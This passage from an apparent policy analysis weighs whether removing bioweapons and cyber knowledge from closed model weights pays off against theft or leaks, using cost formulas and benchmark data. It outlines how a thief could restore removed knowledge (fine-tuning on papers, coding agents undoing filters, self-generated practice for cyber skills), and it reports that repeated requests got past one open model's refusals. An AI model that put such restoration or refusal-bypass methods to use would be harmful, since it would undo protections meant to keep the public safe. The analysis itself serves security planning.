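| p, chance of loss | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.004H to 0.04H | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.0035H to 0.0525H |
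| r, chance of restoring | 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.08H down to 0.0016H | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.0225H down to 0.0025H |
| s, share available elsewhere | 0 to 0.60 | 0.02H down to 0.008H | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.028H down to 0.00175H |

For state theft, r matters most. Varying r across its range changes the protection's value fiftyfold, compared with tenfold for p and two-and-a-half-fold for s. When r is close to 1, small errors in it have large effects. For example, if a state would fail to restore the knowledge 20% of the time instead of 10%, the protection is worth twice as much. No experiment so far can distinguish between those two figures for a frontier model.

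For a leak, s and p matter most, with r not far behind. But the starting value of 0.3 for r is probably too low, because one person can restore the knowledge and share the result with everyone. Suppose n people are able to restore the model, and each has an independent chance a of doing so and publishing it. Then

r = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

With 100 such people, r is 0.3 only if each has a chance of about 0.36%. If each has a 2% chance, r rises to 0.87 and the value of removal falls from 0.0175H to about 0.003H.

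Few hobbyists would want to publish a model retrained for weapons work, and doing so could get them into serious legal trouble. But some people would have innocent reasons to restore a model's knowledge of a broader subject. A biologist who found that a leaked model was poor at virology might fine-tune it on ordinary papers and share it with colleagues. Removing only a narrow body of knowledge gives such people less reason to repair the model.

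### What open-weight models already offer

A thief gains little from what stolen weights contain on a subject if a freely available model covers it nearly as well, so removing that knowledge adds little protection. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, makes the same point about refusals in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, arguing that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

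One estimate of s comes from how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

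The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on material resembling a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model performs on an unfamiliar problem.

Scores in the subjects a developer might remove are more directly relevant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own, Beam.

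| Test | Best open-weight model | Reference score for human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, text questions only | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% |
| World-Class Biology (rare expert knowledge) | 47.9% | 14% |
| Molecular biology | 59.3% | 33% |

All 13 models beat the specialists on the pathogen test, and the weakest model scored 48.3%. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Anyone can therefore already download models that contain much of the knowledge researchers have tried to remove.

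The closed models still know more. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that OpenAI model scored 68% on World-Class Biology. The best open-weight model got about 70% as many questions right, although the two tests used different set-ups. A share of correct test answers isn't a share of harm, so s need not be about 0.7. Suppose a project has five hard steps, each model's chance of getting a step right equals its score on this test, and a single mistake ruins the project. The open-weight model would then succeed 0.7⁵, or about 17%, as often as the closed one. If the user could notice and correct mistakes, the share would be much higher.

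Reflection AI also gave twenty people without a science education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a past pandemic virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's combined total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices meaningful help.

The trial is too small to support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure what either model added. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. If a larger study confirmed that one novice in ten made substantial progress, that would be a serious finding. Reflection AI has a commercial interest in the answer, because it publishes its weights and justifies this by arguing that its model adds little to existing risk.

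The value of s also rises with time. Suppose open-weight models supply a share s₀ of the harm at first and all of it after a lag of L months. If the stolen model would otherwise be dangerous for N months, the average is

s = 1 − (1 − s₀) × L/N.

With s₀ at 0.5 and a lag of six months, s is 0.75 over one year and 0.875 over two. Using the two-year figure in the leak example lowers the value from 0.0175H to about 0.0044H. The lag starts when the closed model is released, so a copy stolen three months after release is ahead for only three more months. A copy stolen before release would have a longer lead.

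Other developers' decisions also affect s. Reflection AI filtered personal data and "not safe for work" content out of Beam's training text, but it leaves filtering tailored to individual harms to future models. If the leading open-weight developers removed weapons knowledge effectively, s would grow more slowly and removal would be worth more to closed developers too. But older models would still be available, and one capable developer that doesn't filter would be enough to keep s high.

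### Are thieves the people best able to restore the knowledge?

Critics can object that removal fails against the people most likely to steal weights. Anyone who can break into a leading developer probably has the engineers, money and hardware that retraining requires. The people removal would stop, such as an amateur with a harmful idea, can't get the weights. In the formula, cases with a high p therefore also tend to have a high r.

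The size of leading models strengthens the objection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much hardware and expertise that the misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced groups. The same should apply to a leaked closed model. Many people could download it, but most of those who could run it would also have some ability to retrain it.

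Skill may also become less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people undo safeguards, often data filtering, in open-weight models built for biology. A thief who has a leading model also has a capable programming assistant, which could write the code to retrain itself and restore the removed knowledge. The model would have more trouble checking whether its restored answers about viruses were right, because its knowledge of that subject had been removed.

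Defenders of removal have three main replies. One is that the thief may not be the last person to hold the weights. A state might share its copy with contractors or an ally, or lose it to another thief. If there is a 10% chance that a stolen copy later becomes public, and the leak figures then apply, removal gains another

0.20 × 0.10 × H × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.007H.

That adds nearly half to the original 0.016H, but it assumes that the copy that gets out lacks the knowledge. If the state has already restored the knowledge, its contractors would probably be working with the complete version.

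A second reply concerns insiders. An employee with access to the weights may not need any hacking skill, and may know nothing about weapons. If the employee uses the model on the developer's own machines, retraining it is also risky, because a long training job on thousands of virology papers would stand out in the logs. This seems to me the best of the replies, although it works only if the employee can't load a version of the model that still has the knowledge.

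The third reply is that even a thief who will certainly succeed needs time. If restoring the knowledge takes d months and open-weight models would catch up after T months, removal denies the thief a fraction d/T of the advantage. Assuming that the harm is spread evenly over the period, the term (1 − r) in the formula becomes

(1 − r) + r × d/T.

For the state, a delay of one month out of six raises this term from 0.1 to 0.25 and the value from 0.016H to 0.04H. A delay of one week raises the value only to about 0.022H. Computing time would account for little of the delay, because even the largest retraining estimate for a model with 100 billion active weights came to about a day on 100 GPUs. Most of the delay would come from collecting papers, trying different settings and getting specialists to check the answers. A state that had planned the theft could collect the papers in advance.

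These replies show that removal can have some value against a capable thief. It still isn't strong protection, because a month of extra work is a burden for a criminal group but only an inconvenience for a state.

### Why cyber skill is harder to remove than weapons facts

Filtering suits biological weapons knowledge because much of the dangerous material is specific facts from a small set of documents. Skill at cyberattacks depends much more on reading code closely, understanding how a program behaves and writing new code that makes it misbehave. A model learns all of this from ordinary programming data.

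In a recent experiment listed by Epoch AI, researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the code for security fixes to the Firefox browser. Such code can become public before users receive the update. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Comparing the code before and after a fix shows where the flaw was, and a model could still do that if its developer had deleted every hacking tutorial from the training data.

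Defenders such as Mozilla need the same hacking ability as attackers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think the evidence for filtering is better for whole fields of science. They list offensive and defensive hacking among the cases where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work.

Cyber skill is probably also easier to restore. It is easy to check whether a program has broken into a test system, so a thief can generate practice problems, let the model attempt them and train it on the successful attempts, all without an expert. Biology has no equally easy check, because testing a procedure usually takes a laboratory.

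Much of the skill is also available from other models. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the better one, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request was enough to get past the refusal.

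The open-weight models were cheaper too. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A thief who took one of those two models soon after its release would have gained a skill that no open-weight model then offered, but the developer would also have had the most to lose by removing that skill.

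### What removal costs

Knowledge removal most directly harms scientists. Filters and modules have so far removed some ordinary biology along with the targeted knowledge, and a vaccine researcher may need much of what a weapons filter removes. Giving vetted researchers a complete version of the model reduces this harm, but those who can't get approval, perhaps because they work at a small institution or in a country the developer doesn't serve, would still lose access.

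This loss was central to the online debate about Anthropic's decision not to rely on filtering. The Anthropic employee who explained the decision said it wasn't clear that the reduction in weapons risk would outweigh the lost benefits to the life sciences. The Deep Ignorance researcher who replied thought this depends on who needs the knowledge. If only a few scientists need it and the danger comes from the general public, a developer could give more than 99% of users a model with knowledge of the subject up to about first-year doctoral level, and let registered biologists use a fuller version.

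The researcher also granted that people could reasonably debate the drawbacks of filtering a closed model like Claude, but only because such a model has other safeguards. Open-weight models lack those safeguards, so the case for filtering them is stronger. Another participant went further and argued that a filtered model could still look up dangerous material, so the developer would have to monitor its use anyway, and good monitoring would make filtering unnecessary.

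Those arguments work while the developer is running the model. After a theft or leak, a closed model is in much the same position as an open-weight one. The two cases differ in p, which is 1 for a developer that publishes its weights. With the leak figures, removal is therefore worth 0.35H to that developer, twenty times as much as it is to the closed one. Scientists lose the same help either way. Removal from a closed model therefore denies them that help every day for protection that may never be needed, unless it also prevents enough misuse of the ordinary service to justify the loss.

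If filtering fails, retraining adds to the cost. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's tests found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, so a developer can pay for removal and get little benefit. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of weapons-related practical biology.

Suppose all these costs come to $50 million over a model's life. This figure is also illustrative, and it leaves out the value of the research that scientists couldn't do. Removal is worth 0.0335H for the state theft and the public leak combined, so it pays for itself if H is at least $1.5 billion. If a severe epidemic would cost $1 trillion, H reaches that level when the knowledge in the lost weights raises the chance of such an epidemic by 0.15 percentage points.

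With less favourable assumptions, the requirement is much higher. If open-weight models catch up six months into a two-year period, and r for the leak is 0.87, the combined value falls to about 0.005H. The knowledge would then have to raise the chance of an epidemic by about one percentage point. That is close to the 1.2 points in the expert forecasts, but those forecasts concerned AI capabilities in general, not one stolen model.

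The developer could also spend the money on security. In the formula, removing knowledge has the same effect as reducing p by the fraction (1 − r). For state theft, that is a 10% reduction, from 0.20 to 0.18. Security work that halved the chance of theft would be worth 0.08H, five times as much as removal, and would also protect the cyber skills and trade secrets that removal leaves in place. For a leak, removal has the same effect as cutting p by 70%, from 0.05 to 0.015. A cut that large may be hard to achieve by other means if several companies hold copies. If r is 0.87, though, removal is equivalent to a cut of only 13%.

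Knowledge removal competes for money and attention with protections outside AI companies. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models also had to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Of these measures, only DNA screening would still work if model weights were stolen or leaked.
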